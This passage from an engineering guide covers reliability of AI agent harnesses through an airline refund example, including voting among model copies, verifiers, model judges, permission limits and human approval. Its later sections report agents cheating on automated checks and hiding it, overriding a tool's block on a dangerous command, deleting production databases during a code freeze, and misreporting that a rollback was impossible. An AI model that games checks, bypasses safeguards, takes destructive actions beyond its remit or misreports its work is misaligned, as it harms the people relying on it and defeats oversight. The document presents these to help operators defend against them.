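| All copies of the service use the same state | 19 | 3 (15.8%) |
| The database is ready before setup begins | 42 | 6 (14.3%) |
| Running work has time to finish before a stop | 8 | 8 (100%) |
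| The stop signal reaches the agent program | 15 | 3 (20.0%) |
| The agent saves progress during a run | 9 | 1 (11.1%) |
| The server restarts after a crash | 7 | 6 (85.7%) |
| A server keeps running during an update | 8 | 7 (87.5%) |
| Rented resources shut down even after a sudden kill | 22 | 14 (63.6%) |

The other four contracts require that repeated actions do no harm, that interrupted runs resume, that users can reconnect to a half-finished answer, and that memory limits leave room for all simultaneous runs. Of 61 systems that ran agents in the background, 54 had no way to resume an interrupted run.

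Of the 99 systems that lost their state on a restart, 77 had no permanent storage, and the other 22 had it but did not use it for the agent's state. All eight systems in the "time to finish" row used LangGraph's production server, which gives running work up to 180 seconds to finish after a stop signal. But Docker kills the process after 10 seconds by default, and none of the eight had changed that limit.

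To check these judgments, Mastouri and colleagues ran 12 of the systems and caused seven kinds of event, such as restarts and kills. Fourteen of the 16 predicted failures occurred, and all seven predicted successes with a usable result were correct. Both wrong predictions concerned one system, whose downloaded software contained safeguards missing from its public files. On the two systems tested with the production server, interrupted runs resumed automatically but repeated the interrupted step. If that step had been a refund without a key, the customer could have received it twice.

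The researchers also searched 39,261 code changes and issue reports and found 122 repairs of such failures. Most (95) changed only the application's code, and 80 fully provided the missing guarantee. Of 13 repairs meant to let work finish before a stop, 11 left the 10-second limit in place.

The study covers one framework and public Python projects with at least ten GitHub stars, so the percentages may be higher or lower for commercial services. An airline can check its own service by restarting and replacing containers partway through test refunds.

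### Several agents changing the same record

Saved state can also become wrong without a crash. Suppose that, after a storm, a refund agent and a rebooking agent both read the same booking. The rebooking agent moves the passengers to a new flight, and a minute later the refund agent cancels the booking based on its outdated copy. *S-Bus* (2026) reports an experiment in which four agents wrote to one shared entry, and some of their work silently disappeared in all 20 trials.

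A lock gives one agent sole use of the booking, but the agent has to hold the lock while it reads, decides and writes. This can take minutes and keeps every other agent waiting. Shorter locks prevent few conflicts. When Mohammadi and colleagues locked a record only during each tool call, runs averaged 4.91 conflicts, compared with 4.97 without locks.

A version check lets both agents work but rejects outdated changes. Each record has a number that rises with every change. If the refund agent read version 7 and the booking is now at version 8, the booking system rejects the cancellation and returns the current record. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) applies this to shared files and also checks the other files the agent has read. In the airline example, the harness should send the refund only after the booking system accepts the cancellation, because a version check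 on the booking can't reverse a payment.

Isolated workspaces give each agent its own copy of the work, and a program or person merges the results. This suits software projects, but a merge program detects only overlapping edits, so it can miss changes to different files that work separately but not together. A live booking database usually cannot be copied and merged.

Agents can conflict even when they change different things. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent repairing services that run a faulty software version while another creates a trial copy of one of them. The second agent reads the faulty version just before the repair, after the first has already listed the services to fix, so the trial copy keeps the fault even though both agents report success.

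Lyu and colleagues compared several ways to coordinate agents on ten pairs of tasks chosen to conflict. Without coordination, the result was correct in only 13% of trials. With locks, the agents blocked each other so often that they were 1.04 times as fast as when working one after the other. Version checks that made an agent restart its whole task were even slower and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

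The paper's own method notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent then repairs only the affected actions. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time and used 1.15 times as many tokens, but it was correct about 5% less often because agents sometimes dismissed a change that mattered. The method also requires a way to undo each action to be prepared in advance. An action without one, such as a payment, must wait until every agent earlier in a fixed order has finished.

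## Running several copies or models and taking a vote

Keys and logs ensure that a refund goes out only once, but they don't stop the model from approving a refund it should have refused. Redundancy, an old method from hardware engineering, is one way to catch wrong decisions. The harness gives several copies of the model the same input and acts on the answer that most of them give.

The copies should only propose actions. The refund harness could send the same context to the model three times, compare the three proposed tool calls and carry out the majority's choice once. If each copy carried out its own call, the customer could receive three certificates.

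### Two out of three

Suppose each copy is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, and any two wrong copies outvote the right one. Exactly two copies are wrong with probability 3q²(1 − q), because any of the three could be the one that is right. All three are wrong with probability q³. The vote therefore fails with probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³

For q = 0.10 this is 0.028, so the vote removes nearly three quarters of the errors. Voting leaves the error rate unchanged at q = 0.5 and raises it when q is higher. For example, if each copy is wrong 60% of the time, the vote is wrong 65% of the time.

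If two copies both answer a yes-or-no question wrongly, such as whether the policy allows a refund, they always give the same answer. If they both get the amount to pay wrong, their answers may differ. The vote then has no majority, and the harness can collect more votes or send the case to a person.

In the earlier example of a refund with three decisive steps, voting on only those steps takes six extra model calls and raises the success rate from 85% to 97% if errors are independent.

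### A fallible voter and a shared cause

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) drops this formula's assumptions that the voter never fails and that the copies fail independently.

The voter is the program or model that compares the answers. It might treat "$640" and "640.00 USD" as different answers, for example. If the voter fails with probability v, and at least two copies fail with probability Φ, the system fails with probability

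v + (1 − v)Φ

Adding copies can lower Φ, the failure rate of the copies as a group, but the total failure rate never falls below v, the failure rate of the voter. If Φ is 2.8%, a voter that fails 7.4% of the time brings the total back to 10%, the failure rate of a single copy.

Copies can also share a cause of failure, such as a badly worded prompt or a database that reports a cancelled flight as running. This is called common-cause failure. Tunctürk and colleagues borrow a model of it from safety engineering, in which a fraction γ of the best copy's failures comes from a cause that defeats every copy at once. If all copies have the same failure probability q, the shared cause strikes with probability c = γq. Otherwise each copy fails independently with probability r = (q − c)/(1 − c), and the vote fails with probability

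c + (1 − c)(3r² − 2r³)

For q = 0.10, the formulas give these results:

| Conditions | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| One copy alone | 10% |
| Three independent copies, perfect voter | 2.8% |
| A fifth of each copy's failures shared | 3.9% |
| Half of each copy's failures shared | 5.8% |
| Half shared, and a voter that fails 1% of the time | 6.7% |
| All failures shared | 10% |

Adding copies reduces only the errors that copies make independently. If each copy fails 10% of the time and half of those failures are shared by all copies, a vote among a thousand copies will still be wrong 5% of the time.

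### A test on chemical hazard pages

Tunctürk and colleagues applied the method to an agent that reads saved images of European Chemicals Agency web pages and lists a substance's hazard codes. They ran three models ten times on each of nine substances and took a majority vote on each code. No model failed on the two substances with a single code. The table gives the failures on the other seven, followed by the estimated failure rate if substances like these make up 80% of requests.

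| | Failed runs | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, as observed | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. It was far more reliable than the weakest model, but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. The calculated failure rates are based on a voter that fails once in a thousand requests. If the voter failed on 5% of requests, the vote's calculated failure rate would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, and it would lose most of its advantage over Gemini. If the voter failed on 10%, the vote would be worse than Gemini.

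The single vote that failed did so because a server error removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining models then had to agree on each code, and one of them left a code out. When two copies must agree, a mistake by either one loses the right answer. With q = 0.10, this happens 19% of the time, nearly twice as often as with a single copy. If a model's answer is missing, the harness should therefore repeat the call or use a substitute model before counting the votes.

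The sample is very small, with only seven substances. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others, so ten runs on one substance provide little more information than one run. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to between 0.4% and 33.5%, and the observed range for the vote to between 11.6% and 40.1%. These ranges overlap, so the test does not establish a difference between GPT-5-mini and the vote. It also does not show that the models fail independently. Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same substance, but if one model fails on one of the seven substances and the other on three, there is a four in seven probability of no overlap by chance.

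### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with voting. The researchers built a system called MAKER and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. A model that made one mistake per thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes in a solution of that length.

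MAKER uses a separate agent for each move:

1. The harness sends the model the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model answers with the next move and the resulting positions.
3. If the answer is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, the harness discards it and asks again.
4. The harness counts each remaining answer as a vote and accepts one when it has k more votes than any other. The next agent starts from the accepted positions.

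To find the right k, suppose each vote is correct with probability p and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that the correct answer wins, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The wrong answer now wins, and the new sequence is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k, because it has k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones. This factor is the same for every winning sequence, so the correct answer wins with probability

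1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

By the series rule, the chance of getting all s steps right is this number to the power s. Setting that equal to a target t and solving for k gives

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up

For 1,048,575 steps and a 95% target, the numerator is −16.8. With one error per 1,000 steps, the denominator is −6.9 and the ratio is 2.4, so k is 3. With one error per 100 steps, the denominator is −4.6 and the ratio is 3.7, so k is 4. Rounding up matters because, at one error per 1,000 steps, a lead of 2 would give only a 35% chance of finishing without a mistake.

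The required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. At one error per 1,000, a task a thousand times longer would need a lead of 4 instead of 3. The total number of model calls is roughly k times the number of steps, so the million-move puzzle takes a little over three million calls.

MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error, using k = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a separate reasoning phase. Nearly all the cost came from the first three votes on each step, although one step needed 18 rounds.

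Discarding suspicious answers helped mainly by preventing errors from coinciding. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, but long answers were too rare to change the average error rate much. When Meyerson and colleagues allowed long answers and repaired bad formatting, however, far more steps began with two wrong votes than the one or two expected by chance. Many harnesses repair malformed output to save a model call. A harness that takes votes may do better to discard it, since a formatting mistake can be a sign that the reasoning is also wrong.

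Giving each agent only one move also keeps voting affordable. Two answers that cover many moves match only if every move matches, so longer answers need many more attempts before enough of them agree. With an error rate of 1% per move, giving each agent 1,000 moves would cost more than ten thousand times as much as giving it one, according to the formulas.

### What MAKER needs from a task

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues put the winning strategy in every prompt, so the agents only had to apply it. The disk positions describe the puzzle's whole state in a few lines. Each step has one correct answer under the strategy, and ordinary code can check whether two answers are identical. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle without any model. They use the puzzle only to test whether models can carry out a long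 plan.

A refund meets these conditions only in part. The harness can compare booking numbers, amounts and yes-or-no decisions exactly, so it can take votes on them. Two polite messages to a customer will almost never match word for word. A model could judge whether they mean the same thing, but then the voter could make mistakes. The description of the situation may also be incomplete or wrong. For instance, if the customer has not mentioned that a partner already accepted another flight, more votes will not reveal it.

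The formula for k also treats every step as equally hard. If the model's most likely answer is wrong on even one step, more votes make that answer more likely to win. This did not happen in the 20-disk run, but a few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that one unlucky wording does not affect every copy. They also tried having agents vote on how to divide a task, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

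### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 programmers each write the same missile-defense program and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far too often for their failures to be independent.

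Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 ways, and 48 of the resulting programs passed a 200-case entry test. They then ran these 48 on a million random inputs, and at least two programs failed together on 429 of them. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 115.

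Most of the faulty programs shared one mistake. Two of the program's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in the work of several coding agents, so changing the language or the tool did not remove it.

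Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three, and the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, this comparison depends heavily on one program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the mean for single programs would be about 173.

The improvement from voting looks more modest when measured by the share with no failures, which was 56% for single programs and 68% for groups of three. Groups that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, which is consistent with two members sharing the same mistake. None of the programs written with OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry test failed on any of the million inputs, so a team that used only Codex would have done as well as the best groups.

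Programs can fail together without copying from each other, simply because some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the standard account of this, which Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Let a(x) and b(x) be the chances that two models get input x wrong. Even if chance alone decides each model's result on a given input, they are both wrong with probability

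E[a]·E[b] + Cov(a, b)

where E is the average over all inputs and Cov, the covariance, is positive if the models tend to find the same inputs hard.

Suppose 90% of refunds are easy, with an error rate of 2%, and the rest are hard, with an error rate of 82%. Each copy is still wrong on 10% of refunds overall, as before. But two copies are both wrong 6.8% of the time, compared with 1% under independence, and a vote among three fails 9.3% of the time. The vote almost eliminates errors on easy refunds but slightly increases them on hard ones, so the airline pays for three copies and lowers its error rate by less than one percentage point.

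### Votes between different models

Using different models only partly reduces the overlap in failures. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with a vote among three and 0.91 with a vote among five. The improvement with five was 44% of what independent failures would have given.

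When all the programs came from the same model, votes among three or five achieved only 27% and 24% of that improvement. Changing the programming language made less difference, and changing the prompt made hardly any. Failures overlapped even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed values, where a backup would often be most useful. The researchers also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault.

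The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. The exact figures will not apply to a new service, because the models are older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026 and Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that were very easy or very hard for these models.

The pattern also appears outside programming. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also gave the weakest model, which scored 0.577, as much weight as the best. Still, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have been a safer choice for someone who didn't know which model to use.

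*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives an upper limit on the gain from combining models. If all the models fail together on a fraction β of questions, neither a vote nor a router (software that picks one model for each question) can be right more than 1 − β of the time. The largest possible gain over the best model is therefore that model's error rate minus β. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the law questions, so β was 1.6%. The best model's error rate was 9.5%, so the largest possible gain was 9.5% − 1.6% = 7.9 percentage points. The actual vote scored 6.2 points lower than the best model.

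*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* measured β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, across 67 models from 21 families of providers. Combining the models could have improved on the best single model, but a router trained to choose between them achieved almost none of that improvement. Estimating β from how often pairs of models fail together gave too low a figure, and the error grew as more models joined the pool. Pairwise counts don't capture well how often all the models fail together, so an operator should count those cases directly for the candidate models. This takes many test questions because such cases are rare, and this study found only a small number of them.

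### Accuracy and diversity

Choosing models from different companies does less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models are wrong together:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both models are wrong 10% of the time and ρ is 0.36, they are wrong together 4.2% of the time. Replacing one with a model from another family that has the same error rate, and so lowering ρ to 0.26, reduces this to 3.3%. But if the replacement is wrong 20% of the time, the two are wrong together 5.1% of the time, more often than the original pair despite the lower correlation.

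Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open models on true and false claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both methods used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, so the results may differ for written answers. The same concern applies to panels of model judges.

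These results seem to conflict with those of Nogueira and colleagues, who found that using different models helps more than any other kind of variety, but the two studies made different comparisons. Nogueira and colleagues compared several programs from one model with programs from different models. Gorbett and colleagues always paired two different models and varied only whether they came from the same family. Together, the studies suggest that adding a second model helps more than adding a second copy of the first, and that whether the two models come from the same family matters much less.

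### The Six Sigma Agent's figures

Some published reliability figures for voting assume that copies make errors independently. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) at the agent company Lyzr report that 13 cheap copies with a 5% error rate each can reach 3.4 errors per million actions, the target of the manufacturing quality-control method Six Sigma. They describe the result as 14,700 times more reliable than a single copy.

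According to its appendix, the paper calculates these error rates from the formula for independent votes rather than counting mistakes in the three business uses it describes. The formula gives about 1 error per million for 13 copies. The reported 3.4 per million is the Six Sigma limit, and 13 is the smallest odd number of copies that meets it.

Patel and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.08 between errors when the copies use different model families, and they give a formula for correlated errors:

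(1 − ρ) × (error rate of an independent vote) + ρ × (error rate of one copy)

With ρ = 0.08, this gives 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or about 4,000 errors per million. That would still be 12 times better than one copy, but more than a thousand times worse than the headline figure. According to the paper, its design can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but solving the formula for 13 copies gives a limit of about 0.00005.

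### Choosing between a vote and the best model

A vote among copies of one model helps when the model's mistakes are random slips, as they mostly were in the Towers of Hanoi. An operator can check this by running the model ten times on each of several cases with known answers. If the model gets a case wrong in two of the ten runs, a vote will usually correct it. If it gets the case wrong in eight, a vote will make things worse, and the operator needs to use a better model, write clearer instructions or supply missing information. Random and consistent mistakes can produce the same average error rate, so the operator has to look at each case separately.

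If a model keeps making the same mistakes, adding different models may help, provided they are all about equally accurate. Suppose the airline's best model is wrong on 2% of yes-or-no decisions, and the airline adds two weaker models with equal error rates. Even if all errors are independent, the vote beats the best model only if each weaker model is wrong less than 12.5% of the time. If the weaker models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 3.7% of decisions. They outvote the best model in those cases, so the vote is wrong at least 3.7% of the time, compared with 2% for the best model alone.

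In that case the airline should use the best model alone for decisions and keep the others as backups for outages. It should do the same when the harness has no dependable way to compare answers. If the airline can't tell which model is best, a vote at least protects it from relying on the worst. It should test any option on its own refund cases and compare the results with those of its best model, because the average of several models is much easier to beat.

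Votes can also help identify which cases need a person. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sending a case to a reviewer whenever the copies disagree, though they did not test this. With three independent copies that are each wrong 10% of the time, staff would review 27% of refunds, and only 0.1% would go through with a wrong decision. With the mixture of easy and hard refunds described earlier, staff would review just under 10%, but 5.5% would go through without review because all three copies agreed on the wrong decision.

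## Checking an action before it takes effect

Voting misses any mistake that most of a model's answers share, because it compares those answers only with one another. A check compares a proposed action with something else, such as the booking record, the written policy or a person's judgment. The verifier is the program, model or person that accepts or rejects the action. If the verifier rejects a refund before the harness sends it, no money has moved and the agent can try again.

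### What a check is worth

Suppose each step is wrong with probability e, and the verifier rejects a wrong step with probability d and never rejects a right one. An attempt is then right with probability 1 − e, wrong but accepted with probability e(1 − d), and rejected with probability ed. If the agent makes a fresh attempt after each rejection, only accepted attempts count, and together they have probability 1 − ed. The share of accepted steps that are wrong is therefore

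e(1 − d) / (1 − ed)

For e = 0.05 and d = 0.9, this is 0.005 / 0.955, or about 0.005. The ten-step refund then succeeds about 95% of the time instead of 60%.

Real verifiers also reject some right steps. If f is the chance of such a false alarm, the remaining error is

e(1 − d) / ((1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d))

With f = 0.1, the remaining error rises only from 0.52% to 0.58%, but the verifier rejects 14% of attempts instead of 4.5%. The agent needs an average of 1 / 0.86, or 1.16, attempts per step. If a check costs as much as the step itself, each step costs 2 / 0.86, or 2.3, times as much as an unchecked one. A harness that stops after three rejections of the same step would hand 2.7% of ten-step refunds to a person.

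The gain shrinks when a retry repeats the same mistake. Suppose half of the mistakes occur on steps the agent always gets wrong, perhaps because it misreads one clause of the policy. It proposes the same wrong refund after every rejection, and a verifier that misses one wrong proposal in ten at random will eventually accept it. With unlimited retries, 2.8% of accepted steps are wrong and the refund succeeds only 76% of the time. The chance that a repeated mistake gets through is 10% with one attempt, 19% with two and 27% with three, so the harness should hand the step to a person after one or two rejections.

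A rejected attempt can become an example to follow. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models on reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. After an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated anyway. Vaid studied how cheating spreads between teammates, not how one agent retries its own work, but a harness may still work better if it removes the rejected attempt from the context and keeps only the reason it was rejected.

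### Six kinds of verifier

The table runs from the strictest verifiers to the loosest.

| Verifier | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and type check | A missing booking number, or an amount in words | A valid number for the wrong booking | Almost nothing |
| Business rule in code | A refund larger than the fare, or a cancellation after the first flight | Rules nobody has coded, and false data in the record | Programming, and updates when the policy changes |
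| Reading the record back | A cancellation that the agent reported but never made | A completed change that breaks the policy | One more query |
| Tests | Code that fails on a known case | Cases nobody thought of, and code that only imitates a solution | Writing the tests and running them |
| Model as judge | A message that promises something the policy forbids | Mistakes that both models make | Another model call |
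| Person | Unusual circumstances that no rule foresaw | Whatever the reviewer has no time or information to notice | Minutes of paid work, and a delay |

A rule in code always gives the same result for the same action, so repeating a mistake won't get it past a rule that covers it. Rules catch all the mistakes they cover and none of the others, so their d is the share of the agent's mistakes that they cover. For the airline, a few lines of code could compare the booking time and the flight status with the policy before each cancellation. Such rules are the best place to start because they cost little to run and the agent's arguments can't change their results.

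Reading the record back after an action can't prevent an error in that action, but it can protect the next step. For example, the harness can cancel a booking, query the booking system to confirm the new status, and only then send the refund. Putting the step that is hardest to reverse last lets the earlier checks catch errors before it runs.

Passing tests is strong evidence only if the agent can't target the tests directly. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. An operator can hide some tests and prevent the agent from editing any. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in the tasks so that software can record when an agent takes one. Efroni's reason is that both people and model judges can be unreliable at spotting such cheating.

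### Models as judges

A model judge can assess things that code can't, such as whether an explanation to a customer is fair, but its accuracy depends heavily on the task. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Individual judges were right on 64% to 72% of the pairs. A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and they were wrong on about one in eleven of those.

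Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent judges with the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and ρ = 0.391, the result is about 2.2. However many judges join the panel, the number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

The error rates don't apply to refunds, because people disagreed strongly on a third of the pairs, the models included old ones such as GPT-4o, and none of the judges assessed an agent's action. The overlap in errors seems to be more general, since it was about the same when judges chose the better of two answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. But the errors overlapped more among the most accurate judges, including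 those from different providers.

For a single judge, the important quantity is the share of the agent's mistakes that it catches. Gorbett and colleagues calculate it for two models that assess the same claims. When both are equally accurate, it is

d = 1 − (chance that both are wrong) / (chance that one is wrong)

Suppose the agent and the judge are each wrong on 5% of yes-or-no decisions. If their errors are independent, the judge catches 95% of the agent's mistakes, and ten decisions are all correct 97% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the figure reported for models of the same family, the judge catches only 61% of the mistakes, and ten decisions are all correct 81% of the time. A judge that looks up the booking instead of reading the agent's summary should share fewer of the agent's mistakes.

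Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. An operator can ask the judge separately whether the policy allows a refund and whether it forbids it. If the judge answers yes to both, at least one answer must be wrong. But a judge that is consistently wrong passes this test, so the test gives only a minimum for the number of errors.

### The agent's own report

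Asking the agent whether it succeeded takes almost no effort, but the agent answers from the same context that produced the action. If it read the wrong flight date, it will repeat the wrong date in its report. The agents in Li's tests usually reported success even when they had carried out an action twice.

An agent may also misreport what it did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked.

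Some models cheat far more often than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report.

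Small differences in the ranking mean little because the confidence intervals can be wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The tracker also counts cheating, not how often agents falsely report success. But scores vary enough across models to matter for an operator who switches to a fallback model during an outage, because checks that were adequate for the main model may not be for its replacement.

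### Limits on damage

No verifier catches every error, so an operator also has to limit what a wrong action can do. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account. The agent must not be able to waive its permissions or policy gates.

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. A refund agent, for example, needs to read bookings, cancel one booking at a time and refund the card used for payment. It doesn't need a password for the whole database. The harness should hold the credentials and make the calls, so the agent never has a credential it could use elsewhere.

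Written warnings are a poor substitute for an enforced check. Prisma, which makes database software, points out that when its tool blocks a dangerous command, the error message names the option that overrides the block. An agent trying to finish its task adds that option. In one case, a request to add a single field ended with 87 deleted tables. Dang, who works for a security company, reports in *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* that when researchers told five leading models to cheat, one fixed rule at the tool call cut successful cheating by about 79%. The rule may not stop other kinds of cheating.

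Spending limits have to cover totals as well as single payments. If the airline caps each refund at $2,000 but allows 50 an hour, a faulty agent could pay out $300,000 in the three hours before anyone noticed. A further cap of $20,000 an hour would reduce that to $60,000. Similarly, a row limit restricts how much data a command can change, for example by refusing any command that changes more than one booking. After a storm, legitimate refunds will reach these limits too, so the harness should then call a person instead of rejecting customers.

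A dry run lists what a command would change without changing it. Terraform, a tool for setting up and removing servers, has one command that shows a plan and another that applies it. Alexey Grigorev describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* how a Terraform command run by an agent wiped the systems behind an online course platform. Tom's Hardware reports that the recovery snapshots disappeared along with the data, and that the agent had earlier advised against putting two websites on one shared setup. The dry run worked, but in a passage quoted in a Hacker News discussion (dsr12, 2026), Grigorev admits that he let the agent run both commands without reading the plan.

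Delayed deletion hides data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period, during which anyone with access can restore it. It uses some storage and works even when every check has failed. It doesn't help with emails, but a harness can similarly delay a payment for an hour.

Operators should also keep test systems separate from production, the systems that real customers use. Giving them different names is not enough. Prisma's 87 tables disappeared because a settings file in a developer's project pointed at the production database. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) describes a case from July in which Claude Opus 5 mistook production for a test environment, and backups restored only part of the data. The test environment should contain no credentials that work in production, so that an agent that mistakes one for the other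 can't reach production.

### Asking a person

An irreversible action, such as a large payment or a permanent deletion, can wait for a person's approval. But people who have to approve every action tend to stop reading the requests, a problem called approval fatigue. On a stormy afternoon with 20,000 refunds, where each refund needs one approval for a cancellation and another for a certificate, people would have to review 40,000 requests. At 30 seconds each, this would take 333 hours.

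The usual solution is to ask for fewer approvals and present each one better. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 refunds are wrong. Hurried reviewers who see all of them might catch 30% of the mistakes, or 300. If the harness sends them only the 2,000 riskiest refunds, and these include half of the wrong ones, careful reviewers who catch 90% would stop 450. At these detection rates, reviewing the smaller set catches more mistakes as long as it contains over a third of them. The airline can check whether it does by auditing a random sample of the refunds nobody reviewed.

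The harness might require approval for refunds that exceed a certain amount, that can't be reversed, or that several copies of the model disagree on. Irreversible actions are rare in many services. Anthropic found that they made up 0.8% of its customers' tool calls. At that rate, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would mean 8 requests per 1,000 calls.

A good approval request shows facts that the harness has fetched itself, not the agent's account of them. If a customer has already taken the outbound flight, the request could read: "Refund $640. Fare paid: $640. Outbound flight: flown. Policy: staff must handle partly flown trips." A reviewer can see in seconds that the agent is proposing a full refund for a partly flown trip, which they couldn't tell from a request that reads "Approve refund for cancelled flight?"

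Selective approval still depends on someone classifying actions correctly. It also fails if the agent can reach the outside system without going through the approval step, as happened in one of the best-documented incidents of 2026.

### Three incidents

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A model labelled 622 of them (17.2%) as destructive actions and 121 of the 3,607 as severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many runs went well, so these figures don't give a failure rate. In a few cases, accounts from more than one side make it possible to see which control was missing.

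In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period when nothing was supposed to change. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an application. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and no software enforced it. The agent also had access to live data while doing development work. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

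The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. According to The Stack, Masad said that backups existed and that users could restore a whole project with one click. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The agent may therefore have been guessing rather than concealing anything, but a user who believed it would have given up on data that still existed.

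**PocketOS, April 2026.** PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives this sequence in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*:

1. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment and found that a credential didn't match.
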